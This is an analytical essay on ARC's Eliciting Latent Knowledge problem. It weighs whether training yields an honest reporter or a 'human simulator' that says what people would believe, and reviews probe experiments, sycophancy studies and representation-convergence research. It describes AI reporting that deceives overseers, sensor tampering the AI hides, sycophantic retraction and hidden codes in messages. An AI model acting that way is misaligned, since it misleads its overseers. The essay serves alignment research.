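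The second result has the same structure as the SmartVault. In its example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. An AI that has learned to recognize correct code and an AI that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict both get a perfect score. They give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorems are narrower than the title suggests. An agent is "robustly capable" only if it gets the best possible score under every change in its environment. If the score rewards agreement with an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes, an agent must copy those mistakes to get the best possible score. The first result does not cover a training method that accepts a slightly worse score in exchange for a simpler or faster reporter, and ARC was counting on this margin of error.

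The second result applies only to a training method that does not favor any of the agents that score equally well in training. Real training methods favor some of these agents over others, even if no one designed them to. The theorem shows that a perfect record on checkable questions cannot by itself guarantee an honest agent, but it does not give the probability that training produces the simulator.

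Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. The human simulator can therefore appear even when the AI has no alien concepts and differs from the developers only in how much it can work out about those variables.

### Why training might find the translator anyway

Anyone who expects honest reporting to work has to explain why training would favor an honest reporter over a simulator that fits the training data equally well. One possible reason is that the predictor already represents what happened in the vault, so the most natural way for the reporter to answer a question might be to put that information into words. A simulator has to work out from the footage what a human would conclude, without using that information.

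Modelling a person is also complicated. The reporter would need to represent much of what people believe about the world and how they draw conclusions, whereas a translator needs only the links between human concepts and the predictor's. Whether the translator is simpler depends on how hard those links are to describe.

Christiano and colleagues report that some people who are optimistic about alignment expect, roughly, that training on confident answers will generalize to honest answers on harder questions, or that some other practical method will work, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs. ARC was looking for a worst-case method and did not try to refute this view.

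A weakness of the argument from effort is that the predictor may already contain a model of people. If people appear in the footage or write the text that the predictor learns to forecast, predicting well requires predicting what they will do and say. The reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

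They nevertheless analyzed a reporter that builds its model of people from scratch. One reason is that trainers might find a way to block the reuse, but this would not stop a reporter from learning to model people on its own. They also wanted a counterexample that applied to predictors in any domain. These are good reasons for a worst-case analysis, but the choice makes the human simulator look more contrived than it is. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it needs almost no additional training to predict what a person would conclude.

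A bad reporter may not need a full model of human thought. Because all the tampering in the SmartVault's training data is blatant, a reporter could do well by describing what the footage appears to show, with some allowance for obvious tricks. It would fail in the same cases as the human simulator, so showing that human thought is hard to simulate would not rule out the failure.

### What if the labeller knows the plan?

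The builder next proposed replacing the observer, who labels the result after watching the video, with a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Since operators know what they set out to do, they can correctly label tampering that an observer would miss.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that has 100 software vulnerabilities a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If the observer's three ideas were drawn at random from the 100, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time. A reporter that imitates the observer will disagree with many of the labels, so training will penalize it.

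The breaker answered by improving the simulator. An observer who heard the operator's explanation could follow it, so nothing in the plan is beyond human understanding. A reporter could therefore imitate an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. That reporter would notice number 9 and agree with the operator.

No reporter can do this perfectly in general. For instance, an operator could encrypt a message, and an observer of equal ability might take exponentially long to recover the text. ARC's improved simulator does the best inference it can using human concepts.

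This is enough to match the direct translator in training. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage after an attack on vulnerability 9, it must have recognized the vulnerability. ARC reasons that the simulator can then recognize it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator has nothing to translate, so it gets the answer wrong too.

| How the camera was attacked | Imitates the observer | Best inference with human concepts | Direct translator |
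|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a vulnerability the observer thinks of | Right | Right | Right |
| Training: one the observer misses but the predictor finds | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Training: one that both observer and predictor miss | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Later: a physical effect unknown to people | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

For the last row, ARC imagines an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent. No human has the concepts to recognize the attack, so no operator could have planned it for the training data.

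The improved simulator is a less natural result of training than the original. The original copies the process that produced the labels, while the improved one imitates an ideal observer who doesn't exist and must search through many possible explanations to answer a single question. The counterexample assumes that training would produce a reporter that does this search even though the predictor already contains the answer.

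ARC also considered a reporter that predicts what the *operator* would answer. An operator who carried out the transistor attack would most likely have stumbled on it by accident and would be as surprised as any observer, so a reporter simulating that operator would report no tampering. ARC conceded that an accident is not really the most likely explanation of such an attack, but thought a model might still generalize this way because nothing so improbable had come up in training. The most likely explanation could be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a smarter AI now chooses the actions.

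Operator labels don't guarantee honesty, but they limit the failure to tampering that people could not have devised themselves. That would be a substantial improvement for an AI whose plans mostly stay within human understanding, though it would offer no protection in the cases ARC cared about most.

### An experiment with Alice and Bob

Researchers can use language models to test which answer a reporter learns when the training data fit more than one. Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning (further training) eight existing language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no style questions. The original models had about 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

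Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and an answer that followed a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 21 + 34 = 65. For geography, he takes a region's most populous city to be its capital.

The researchers then trained *probes*. A linear probe scores a statement as true or false by taking a weighted sum of the activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. The probe acts as the reporter and the language model as the predictor.

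The most important probes were trained only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. The labels on these questions matched both whether the statement was true and what the model was about to answer. The researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the truth and the model's answer differ.

They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To compare a probe with the best and worst outcomes, they computed

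share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how accurately a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts predicts the truth, and the ceiling is how accurately a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts does. On Bob's hard questions, the best method reached 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which implies a floor of roughly 0.55. When the researchers did not restrict training to easy questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

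When the models gave a wrong answer, they usually still represented the correct one internally, and a probe trained only on easy, truthful cases could find it. The share recovered also rose with the original model's capability. This is fairly strong evidence that honest reporting can generalize, and it counts against the idea that a reporter will by default repeat whatever was rewarded in training.

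But a language model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depended on which layer the probe was trained on. The researchers trained a separate probe on each. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give, so the same labels produced different reporters at different layers. Two methods that needed no true-or-false labels to find a direction, one of them Contrast-Consistent Search, rarely shifted towards Bob's answers, but they were less accurate to begin with.

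The researchers dealt with this by choosing the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of data the probes were trained on. This rule needs no examples from Bob, so a developer could use it in practice. But the researchers adopted it partly because they had already seen middle layers generalize better, and that pattern may not hold in a model with a different structure or training history.

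Fine-tuning also put both characters in the model. Alice's correct answers were part of the training data, so training directly encouraged the model to compute them and keep them distinct from Bob's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry, and that the new knowledge did not have to compete for space with much else. They find it implausible that an ordinary language model keeps a representation of what Jennifer Aniston believes active in most contexts. The probes also recovered less when the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of adjustments, and when they varied the wording of the prompts.

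This experiment differs from ELK most in the kind of mistake people make. Bob follows his false rules on easy and hard questions alike, and the prompt identifies him by name. The experiment has no equivalent of ARC's human, who is right on every question in training and wrong only on questions too hard to check. Mallen and colleagues recognize this limit. They describe a model that always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on examples people can't supervise, and they leave that case to later work.

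They also tried to detect untruthful behavior without working out the right answer. They recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method relies on the model's internal activity looking unusual when it stops telling the truth, so it might miss a model that used one untruthful mechanism throughout.

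### Why would a model keep track of the truth?

We would learn little about other systems from the experiment if the models gained a readable representation of truth only through fine-tuning on Alice's answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect that training on ordinary prediction would also produce one. It uses toy data in which each training example pairs one subject with an attribute, then another subject with another attribute. Both attributes are correct in most examples and random in a small fraction. This imitates how truthful speakers tend to stay truthful and unreliable ones tend to stay unreliable.

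Keeping track of whether a text is true lowers a model's prediction error, without any trainer asking for it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 possible attributes and 90% of examples are truthful. A model that ignores truthfulness gives the correct second attribute about 90% probability and each wrong one 0.1%. A model can instead first check whether the opening pair is correct. If it is, the example is almost certainly truthful, and the model can give the correct second attribute about 99.9%. If it is wrong, the example must be random, and the model can give every attribute 1%. The toy world reproduces the clean linear separation between true and false statements that researchers find in large language models.

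This supports the premise that a predictor may already hold the answer. However, the model is trained to predict what a speaker will write next, which also rewards it for tracking what the speaker believes. If a mistaken speaker makes consistent mistakes, predicting them requires both the truth and the speaker's version of it. A reporter could learn to read either, which is the danger Shiller described.

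In real text, truth is also correlated with writing style, topic and how often a phrase appears, and a probe can pick up on those instead. Researchers can guard against some of this. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), which examines language models told to answer neutrally, truthfully or deceptively, tests its probes on topics they weren't trained on, so memorizing topic words won't help. But a new topic would expose a human simulator only if it included questions that people get wrong.

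Models that give in to users are closer to the natural case, since researchers don't have to add a character like Bob. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies models that answer a factual question correctly and then retract the answer when the user disagrees. The first answer shows that the model could produce the truth. The study traces the retraction to directions in particular attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. As the model replies, these heads focus on the user's disagreement and on the reply that gives in to it.

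This fits the "Chameleon" hypothesis, one of three that Mallen and colleagues wrote down before their experiment. Under this hypothesis, a model computes a central answer, often the truth, and then adjusts it to suit the context. If retractions work that way, a reporter could read the central answer before the adjustment. But finding where a model responds to disagreement doesn't establish that the original answer survives elsewhere in the network. Researchers also can't identify a retraction of this kind unless they already know the right answer, while ARC's human simulator goes wrong on questions that nobody can check.

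## Could an AI's concepts differ so much from ours that translation fails?

No operator could have planned the transistor attack, so ARC's builder next proposed teaching the operators more, to help them check answers they otherwise couldn't.

ARC models a person's understanding as a Bayes net, so learning means adding or changing nodes. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the usual ways of learning, including reading a book, thinking through an argument and running an experiment. AI assistants would speed this up and explain what they found. People would then use their improved understanding to operate the vault and label the videos.

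The assistants might be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification are meant to prevent this, roughly by training AIs only on tasks that people can repeatedly split into pieces small enough for a person to judge. ARC knew of many possible problems with these methods but assumed they would work, because Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would arise even then.

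### Prediction may be cheaper than explanation

The breaker answered that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent changes the predictor in whatever way reduces its error, while people change their picture of the world in ways they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge equally efficiently, and either could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. The breaker needs only one kind that gradient descent learns efficiently, that people can't learn with the resources available, and that makes it possible to tamper with the camera.

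In the AlphaFold comparison, a model that predicts how proteins fold takes much less compute to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. ARC imagined a future in which the best way to deal with biology is to train large networks, and all people know about those networks is that they predict well.

ARC offered the comparison as an intuition and gave no figures. The comparison also involves a harder kind of explanation than the vault's owner needs. The owner needs to know that this plan will corrupt the camera's memory, but not why transistors misbehave under some odd condition. Someone still has to label the video, though, and a labeller who simply takes an assistant's word for it faces the same problem with the assistant. The labeller needs an explanation of the attack that they can check, which may or may not be much easier to produce than a full theory of transistors.

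Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that to defeat this counterexample, a builder would have to argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. They did not see how to make that argument, or how to catch out a breaker who says "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by some method. Because this breaker never has to describe a fact that people can't learn, the counterexample is less specific than the original human simulator, whose behavior anyone can write down.

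The counterexample also depends on limiting how much computation a solution can use. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest announcement, someone asked whether ELK would be solved if computation didn't matter. ARC guessed that AI-assisted science still wouldn't work, at least not without a lot more effort, but that the counterexamples get "weirder". ARC also acknowledged that such methods feel as though they work with enough computation, and that it stressed the computation they need partly to explain why it disliked them. So a critic who thinks developers would pay for safety has good reason to give this counterexample less weight.

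### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could try to use it on their own understanding. *Imitative generalization*, the target of Christiano's atom-by-atom story, would do this in three steps:

1. Consider all the changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Train a model that says, for any proposed change, what a person with AI assistants would predict after making it.
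3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty on changes that people find improbable.

With Z for the change, xᵢ for what the person sees in situation i, and yᵢ for what happens next, the search looks for the Z with the highest

score(Z) = log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

The first term is the person's estimate, before seeing the data, of how likely the change is to be right, and the sum measures how well they predict after adopting it. The search is meant to teach people about transistors without changing their idea of a diamond. They could then label the transistor attack correctly, and a reporter that reasoned with their old concepts would mislabel it and score worse in training.

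The breaker replied that the best-scoring model might no longer include "diamond" or "robber" at all. A person who adopted that model could predict the video very well but have no idea how to say whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues add that the new model could also have the same nodes as the old one but with different meanings, which would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed.

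The penalty on improbable changes offers limited protection, because with enough data even a tiny advantage in prediction outweighs a strong preference for familiar ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change keeps familiar objects and on average gives 90% probability to what actually happens, while a stranger one gives 91%. Over 10,000 predictions, the stranger change gains 10,000 × ln(0.91/0.90), or about 110 points. To cancel that gain, people would have to consider the stranger change about 10⁴⁸ times less probable beforehand.

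But the tiny advantage is an assumption. If a model could keep "diamond" and predict just as well, the penalty would break the tie in favor of the familiar version. The counterexample therefore works only if using familiar concepts makes the model less accurate or requires more computation, which ARC did not show.

The counterexample also requires the AI's unfamiliar model of the world to be broad. Developers might be able to use gradient descent only for well-defined topics such as transistors, and leave people to think about vaults and thieves as they always have. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside, because they chose to look for a method that works for AIs that quickly build broad, useful and incomprehensible models of the world. For a developer whose AI is a collection of narrow tools, the possibility of losing the concept "diamond" is much less threatening.

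A contest participant suggested a simpler objection that doesn't depend on alien concepts. Training a model to imitate how people would reason with new instructions might be harder than training one to predict the outcome directly. Imitative generalization would then take too many resources to be practical. The missing diamond was not the only obstacle, since ARC had already called the proposal more speculative than AI-assisted science and more likely to run into important difficulties.

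ARC still saw some hope of solving the problem after this. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the aliens who simulate our universe give us their code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns the simulation into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules from scratch. With the simulation, they could watch it run, try to match its parts to familiar things, and perhaps feel the right match "click into place" within a few years.

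However, ARC wanted to be able to say how people would recognize the right match for any model they might receive, and a feeling that something clicks is not yet a training method. One commenter pointed out that people could in principle print out the AI's Bayes net and study it, but nobody has a printout of the human one. The two can't be compared directly, so checking a translation has to rely on human judgment, which a human simulator would satisfy.

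### Three ways for concepts to come apart

Christiano and colleagues call the search for this match *ontology identification*. They describe three kinds of mismatch, with very different opinions of each.

| Mismatch | How people think | How the AI thinks | ARC's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-level physics | Solid objects and fluids | Atoms, or vibrating strings | A useful picture, but not very likely |
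| Higher-level abstractions | Individuals with beliefs and preferences | Unfamiliar laws about memes and sociology | Possible, with no estimate of how likely |
| Messy | Familiar concepts | Processes that people might not recognize as concepts at all | By far the biggest worry |

According to a footnote on physics, if an AI did think in deeper physical terms, this would be an unusually good case for human science, because people could track how the new structures make up the old ones. A suitable penalty would also probably pick out the right translation. This fits history, since chemists learned that a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms and can still tell when a diamond is missing from a ring.

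An AI with concepts at a higher level than ours might make long-range forecasts from laws about whole societies without ever referring to what any individual wants. Epidemiologists do something similar when they forecast the number of flu cases in a city without representing any patient. Such a forecaster doesn't know whether a particular resident has the flu, and ARC counts a wrong answer as a counterexample only if the AI knows the right one. ARC's case therefore needs an AI that could also predict what individuals will do and say, as a strong predictor should, but without any obvious representation of their beliefs.

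In another footnote, ARC tries to describe the messy case, in which the AI's rules for how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things. The AI might look at a familiar structure in two ways at once, or reason from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy among them. But ARC's main concern was with models that people lack the language to describe. Its preferred example was large language models, in which researchers in 2021 recognized some internal structures but could not understand many others. Such models might think mostly in human concepts that nobody has located yet. They might also do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation, and become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

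ARC also considered the optimistic story plausible, but objected that its proponents may lack imagination and that nobody knew enough to be confident.

The cases ARC can describe exactly tend to be of the physics kind, such as the predictor with a node for every point in space or a later example based on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. ARC thinks that kind is unlikely, and it can describe the kind it fears most only loosely. Readers who want to know how real AIs will turn out have only that loose description to go on, and a builder can't check it for contradictions.

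Vagueness is a problem for the builder too. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what a translation should do, or even why one should exist. They picture the human's net and the predictor's net both forecasting well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A translation would go from the predictor's net to reality, and from there to the human's net. Both steps are easy to imagine in the physics case, but in the messy case it isn't clear what the first step would look like.

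### Forcing the AI to use human concepts

A commenter on the contest announcement proposed avoiding the mismatch by giving the AI a higher score in training when people doing "digital neuroscience" found its insides easier to interpret. An AI with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar, and people could train it intensively and still understand its concepts.

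Ajeya Cotra argued that requiring an AI to use familiar concepts would be uncompetitive. If the best predictor is incomprehensible, a developer who insists on familiar concepts gets a worse predictor, and a less careful developer overtakes them. She thought the requirement might still work in practice if the loss were small and developers agreed not to build the scarier version, but ARC wanted a solution that didn't depend on agreement.

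The commenter then asked why lost performance wasn't an objection to every penalty ARC considered, since they all push training away from the easy option. Mark Xu replied that those penalties change only the reporter, which ARC hoped would need little computation, perhaps 10% as much as the predictor. If the predictor uses 100 units of computation and the reporter uses 10, doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110 to 120. If a predictor restricted to human concepts needed twice the computation to forecast equally well, the total would rise to 210.

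Christiano was more worried about how to write the scoring rule. If it rewards interesting-looking neurons, training will produce neurons that look interesting but may have nothing to do with how the model makes predictions. He thought very good digital neuroscientists might make the proposal work, but that their discoveries would then deserve most of the credit. To answer the objection that comprehensible models may perform worse, the builder would have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs as well.

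Another participant in the discussion suggested making some layers of the network communicate only in ordinary language. People would check that the messages were relevant, and weaker AIs would paraphrase them to break any hidden code. ARC replied that developers could train such a system in two ways. They can train each part to follow a process that people understand, which is safe but limits what the system can do. They can also train the messages to produce good results, but then the sentences may be readable while nobody understands why the results are good, so readable messages don't prove that the model uses words as people do.

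*ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry by Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar with advice from Rohin Shah, applied a similar idea to the reporter. It requires the model to make its predictions from the reporter's output. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that will rip an hour later. A reporter that says only what a human would believe leaves out the screen, so the model fails to predict the rip, while a direct translator would tell the model about the screen.

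Making a model predict through a bottleneck of human concepts works to the extent that those concepts can carry the information that matters for prediction. They can easily describe a fake screen, and they might capture a physics mismatch, since people can describe atoms at great length. If people have no concept for an effect, that information is lost whichever reporter training finds, and the model predicts worse than one without the bottleneck.

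All these proposals would take few extra resources if capable models use roughly human concepts anyway, but many if they don't. ARC's objection that the proposals require too many resources therefore depends on a factual question about which it had little evidence in 2021.

### Would capable minds arrive at the same concepts?

The main reason for optimism about translation is that any good predictor has to model the same world. John Wentworth, one of the researchers behind the example in which a plan permanently deceives every sensor, holds a version of this view known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. It relies on the fact that most details of an object make no difference far away from it. Across a room, a camera's picture of a diamond depends on the stone's position, its shape and how it bends light, but hardly at all on how each atom vibrates. A short summary of the diamond is therefore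 enough to predict almost all of its effects at a distance. If the hypothesis is right, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and very different minds will learn roughly the same ones.

This is a good argument against the physics mismatch, since an AI that tracked every atom in the vault would do a huge amount of computation for almost no gain in accuracy. It is much weaker against higher-level mismatches, because the useful summary changes with distance. For predicting what a city will do in ten years, most facts about any one inhabitant may matter as little as individual atoms do in the vault, and a mind that works at that scale could have natural abstractions that don't include individuals. The main disagreement between Wentworth and ARC is about the messy case. Wentworth's view gives a reason to expect tidy summaries inside a good predictor, but ARC doubted that anyone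 should count on finding them.

The argument is also about what is useful for prediction, and tampering can change what is useful. The "lazy" predictor in that example has an ordinary concept of a diamond and applies it to the fake.

Even if an AI shares a human concept, we still have to find that concept in the AI's model. Wentworth calls the general question the *pointers problem*: which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the variables in an agent's own model? Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification, and note that Wentworth thinks it accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal. So someone can expect AIs to learn the same natural abstractions as humans and still think ELK is hard.

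*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* also drew on conversations with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Adam Shimi. The claim in its title would undermine part of ELK's plan, which is to teach an AI human concepts through neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and leave the value judgments to people. But people may extend a concept to new cases according to what they care about. If a thief cuts the diamond into two smaller stones and leaves both on the pedestal, whether "the diamond" is still there may depend on whether its owner loved it or meant to sell it. An AI whose concept matches people's in ordinary cases could then disagree with them in strange ones. This is close to Charlie Steiner's worry about "the same diamond", and ARC avoids much of it by considering only clear-cut questions.

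### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers can test a related idea on trained models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, claims that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Images and text both reflect the same world, so models that learn from either should move toward the same representation of it. The paper attributes the convergence to larger models and to more varied data and tasks.

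A simple way to measure agreement between two models is to compare neighbors. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, one can list the ten other photographs that an image model places closest to it and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption, then count how many items appear in both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbors by chance, so a much higher figure means that they group things in similar ways.

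If two models agreed on every distance between items, translation would be easy, because rotating, reflecting and shifting one arrangement would turn it into the other. If they agree only on which items are close together, one arrangement could be a stretched and bent version of the other, and translation could be complicated. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a pattern closer to the second case. Models agree on how items relate to one another, even at large scale, but the tendency of bigger models to agree more weakens as the test demands closer agreement on distances. Similar results for video and text suggest that the pattern isn't limited to one pairing. This counts against completely alien concepts, but it leaves room for a milder problem in which models group things alike and encode them differently.

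Some of the measured agreement between models may be due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), it argues that apparent alignment may partly reflect a growing number of possible chance correlations. For example, with 100 items, a random, unrelated feature will have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, with a given variable about 0.24% of the time. Ten random features will usually include no such match, while 10,000 will include about 24. If larger models have more features to compare, they could look more alike without having learned anything in common.

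*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, across kinds of data and even between models and human brains, but finds no consensus about what the representations are converging to. The answer matters for ELK, because models could all come to represent the world in the same way and people could still find that representation hard to read.

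*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the disjunction problem, an older philosophical difficulty that matters more for ELK than the dispute about statistics. Suppose a network has a feature that is active whenever a diamond is in the room, and also whenever the camera shows a perfect fake. The feature could mean "diamond", or it could mean "diamond or convincing picture of one". If the data contain no perfect fakes, measuring what the feature varies with can't distinguish the two meanings. The paper argues that such methods, including those Huh and colleagues used, can't resolve the problem, and suggests looking instead at what a representation does in a task. So even strong agreement between two models wouldn't show whether they share the owner's concept of a diamond or one that includes convincing pictures. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the cases where the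 camera shows a convincing fake.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from a theorem that diverse and comprehensive tasks are the key factor in making models' representations converge. If so, a model with both a broad picture of the world and thoroughly alien concepts, as ARC imagined, is less likely. A narrow system, such as one that only forecasts the footage from a single vault, would be more likely to develop odd concepts. However, broad competence beyond the human level could also bring useful concepts that no person has, and an attack like the one on the transistors needs only one of them.

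This evidence has little bearing on people unless models converge on *human* concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test. If models approach an ideal representation as they grow and improve, and human brains share that representation, then larger and more competent models should match brain activity better. A clear positive result would be evidence against the higher-level mismatch, in which capable models move beyond human categories. The evidence would be weaker for language models, because they learn many human concepts directly from what people write. ARC's predictor instead learns from cameras and sensors, and people never tell it which parts of the footage matter.

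The closest match to that predictor is a *world model*, a network that forecasts how a situation will change after a given action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored and sets out to study whether learning to predict consistently drives it. Besides counting shared neighbors, the paper discusses *model stitching*, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another to see whether the combination works. Stitching is closer to what ELK requires, because the connecting piece has to translate and can fail visibly. A reporter, though, would have to connect a network to a person's understanding, and people can check the result only when they already know what happened.

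## Do the failure stories against simplicity and speed penalties hold up?

When the direct translator and the human simulator answer every checkable question equally well, more questions of the same kind can't separate them. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a difference inside the reporters that training could use. Training would minimize

total = error on the questions + λ × penalty

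The penalty grows with some feature of the reporter, such as its size or running time, and λ sets how heavily that feature counts. If no label is wrong, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same error, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder has to argue that the direct translator has the smaller penalty on some measure, and the breaker has to describe a predictor for which it doesn't. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that none of their penalties succeeds in every case. They do think the penalties narrow the range of cases in which training selects the human simulator.

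### Is the translator simpler?

A direct translator should take fewer bits to describe than a human simulator, because it needs only a rule that picks out each concept in the predictor's model, while the simulator has to contain the human's whole Bayes net and a procedure for inference.

A trainer could favor simple reporters by penalizing large parameters, or by stopping training before the reporter learns anything elaborate. ARC thought one counterexample would defeat essentially all such methods, so it didn't choose between them.

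The gap between the translator and the simulator widens if the trainer builds a reporter that answers only one question, such as whether there is a diamond in a particular place. The translator then needs rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human net to answer well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would help, since the trainer could require a general reporter to agree with it.

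The breaker answers that the simulator's size depends only on the human's net, while the translator's size depends on the predictor's net. If the predictor's net keeps growing, nothing obvious limits the size of the translator, even for a single question. ARC imagines a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to count the people in a room. Four layers of abstraction (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields) could separate the human's model from the predictor's, and each may make the translation more complicated.

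ARC gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits and each layer adds 1 million bits to the translator.

| Layers of abstraction | Translator (million bits) | Simulator (million bits) | Penalty favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Translator |
| 4, as in ARC's example | 4 | 10 | Translator |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | Simulator |

With these numbers, the translator has a much lower penalty than the simulator at the four layers ARC names, and it loses only beyond ten. ARC concedes that its physics example "isn't particularly realistic" and that the breaker could not scale it up indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. A breaker who needs eleven layers may therefore not find that many. But if each layer took 3 million bits, four would be enough to give the simulator the lower penalty. Whether the penalty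 would fail on a real predictor depends on quantities that nobody had measured.

It is also reasonable to guess that each physical layer adds the length of its own rule to the total description length, since a rule for finding people among rigid bodies can be applied after a rule for finding rigid bodies among molecules. Running time can grow much faster, because every body contains an enormous number of molecules. The existence of many physical layers is therefore a weaker objection to a simplicity penalty than to a speed penalty.

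In reply to the limits of physics, ARC said that other kinds of mismatch could also make translation complicated, and that existing neural networks already look complex enough for this to be plausible. When it announced its contest, ARC listed "arbitrarily severe" mismatches first among the features that make ELK hard. That is a fair assumption under worst-case rules, but it is the one a critic of the counterexample would dispute.

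Later, in the exchange about how complicated a translator might have to be, an ARC author qualified the claim. The translator's complexity can grow without limit as the predictor grows, but it may never exceed the predictor's. For example, it might always be 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If a model knows only what it uses to predict well, there is some hope that a translator needs no more complexity than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human's model.

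This would keep the overhead of honest reporting low, but it wouldn't make the simplicity penalty work. If the translator were 0.1% of the predictor's size, a predictor of 1 billion bits would need a translator of 1 million bits, which is smaller than the 10-million-bit simulator. A predictor of 100 billion bits would need a translator of 100 million bits, so the penalty would favor the simulator. ARC also thought that messiness might change the scale at which the trouble starts. As a caricature, it suggested that a method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy AI with up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters wouldn't describe a single unified model of the world.

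The breaker has a stronger argument than extra layers, which is that the reporter might borrow the predictor's model of people. A predictor that forecasts human behavior already contains one. If borrowing it takes 500,000 bits in the invented example, the simulator is simpler than even a translator with one layer to cross. ARC's main counterexample left this borrowing out, so it is an easier test of the simplicity penalty than a language model would be.

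### Is the translator faster?

A speed penalty gives the reporter a worse score the more computation it does, or caps that computation. The simulator has to run inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator should be able to look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed.

The breaker again makes the predictor larger. If its net has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may mean examining many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the work at each node is trivial. If the simulator took a fixed amount of time however large the predictor was, a speed penalty would favor the simulator once the predictor was large enough.

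But inference doesn't take a fixed amount of computation. Running a Bayes net forward, from causes to effects, is easy, while reasoning backward from an observation to its best explanation can be extremely hard, because many combinations of hidden causes could have produced it. Suppose a simulator must try every combination of some hidden yes-or-no facts, the translator examines all 10¹³ nodes, and each combination or node takes one operation. With 40 hidden facts, the simulator needs about 10¹² operations and is faster than the translator. With 44 or more it is slower, and with 60 it needs about 10¹⁸ operations.

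The predictor had to do its own inference to forecast the video, and the translator can reuse the result. As the predictor grows, the translator has more finished inference to reuse, which could give honest reporting a lasting advantage.

ARC therefore needed a reason why the simulator's inference would be easy. It agreed that exact inference in the human's net is implausible as a general assumption, since the real world contains hard problems such as decrypting messages. Its counterexample needs only the possibility that the questions asked in *training* don't require solving such problems. Including encrypted messages in training doesn't help the builder, because the predictor might not be able to decrypt them either, and then the translator would have no answer to report and no advantage over the simulator. If all the remaining training questions are easy, the simulator needs a roughly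 constant amount of computation, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator.

So the argument depends on the training data. The builder needs questions whose answers people know and the predictor has already worked out, but which a simulator would need a lot of computation to answer from scratch. Operators know what they did to the vault, so their labels could provide some. Nobody has shown whether people could write enough of them.

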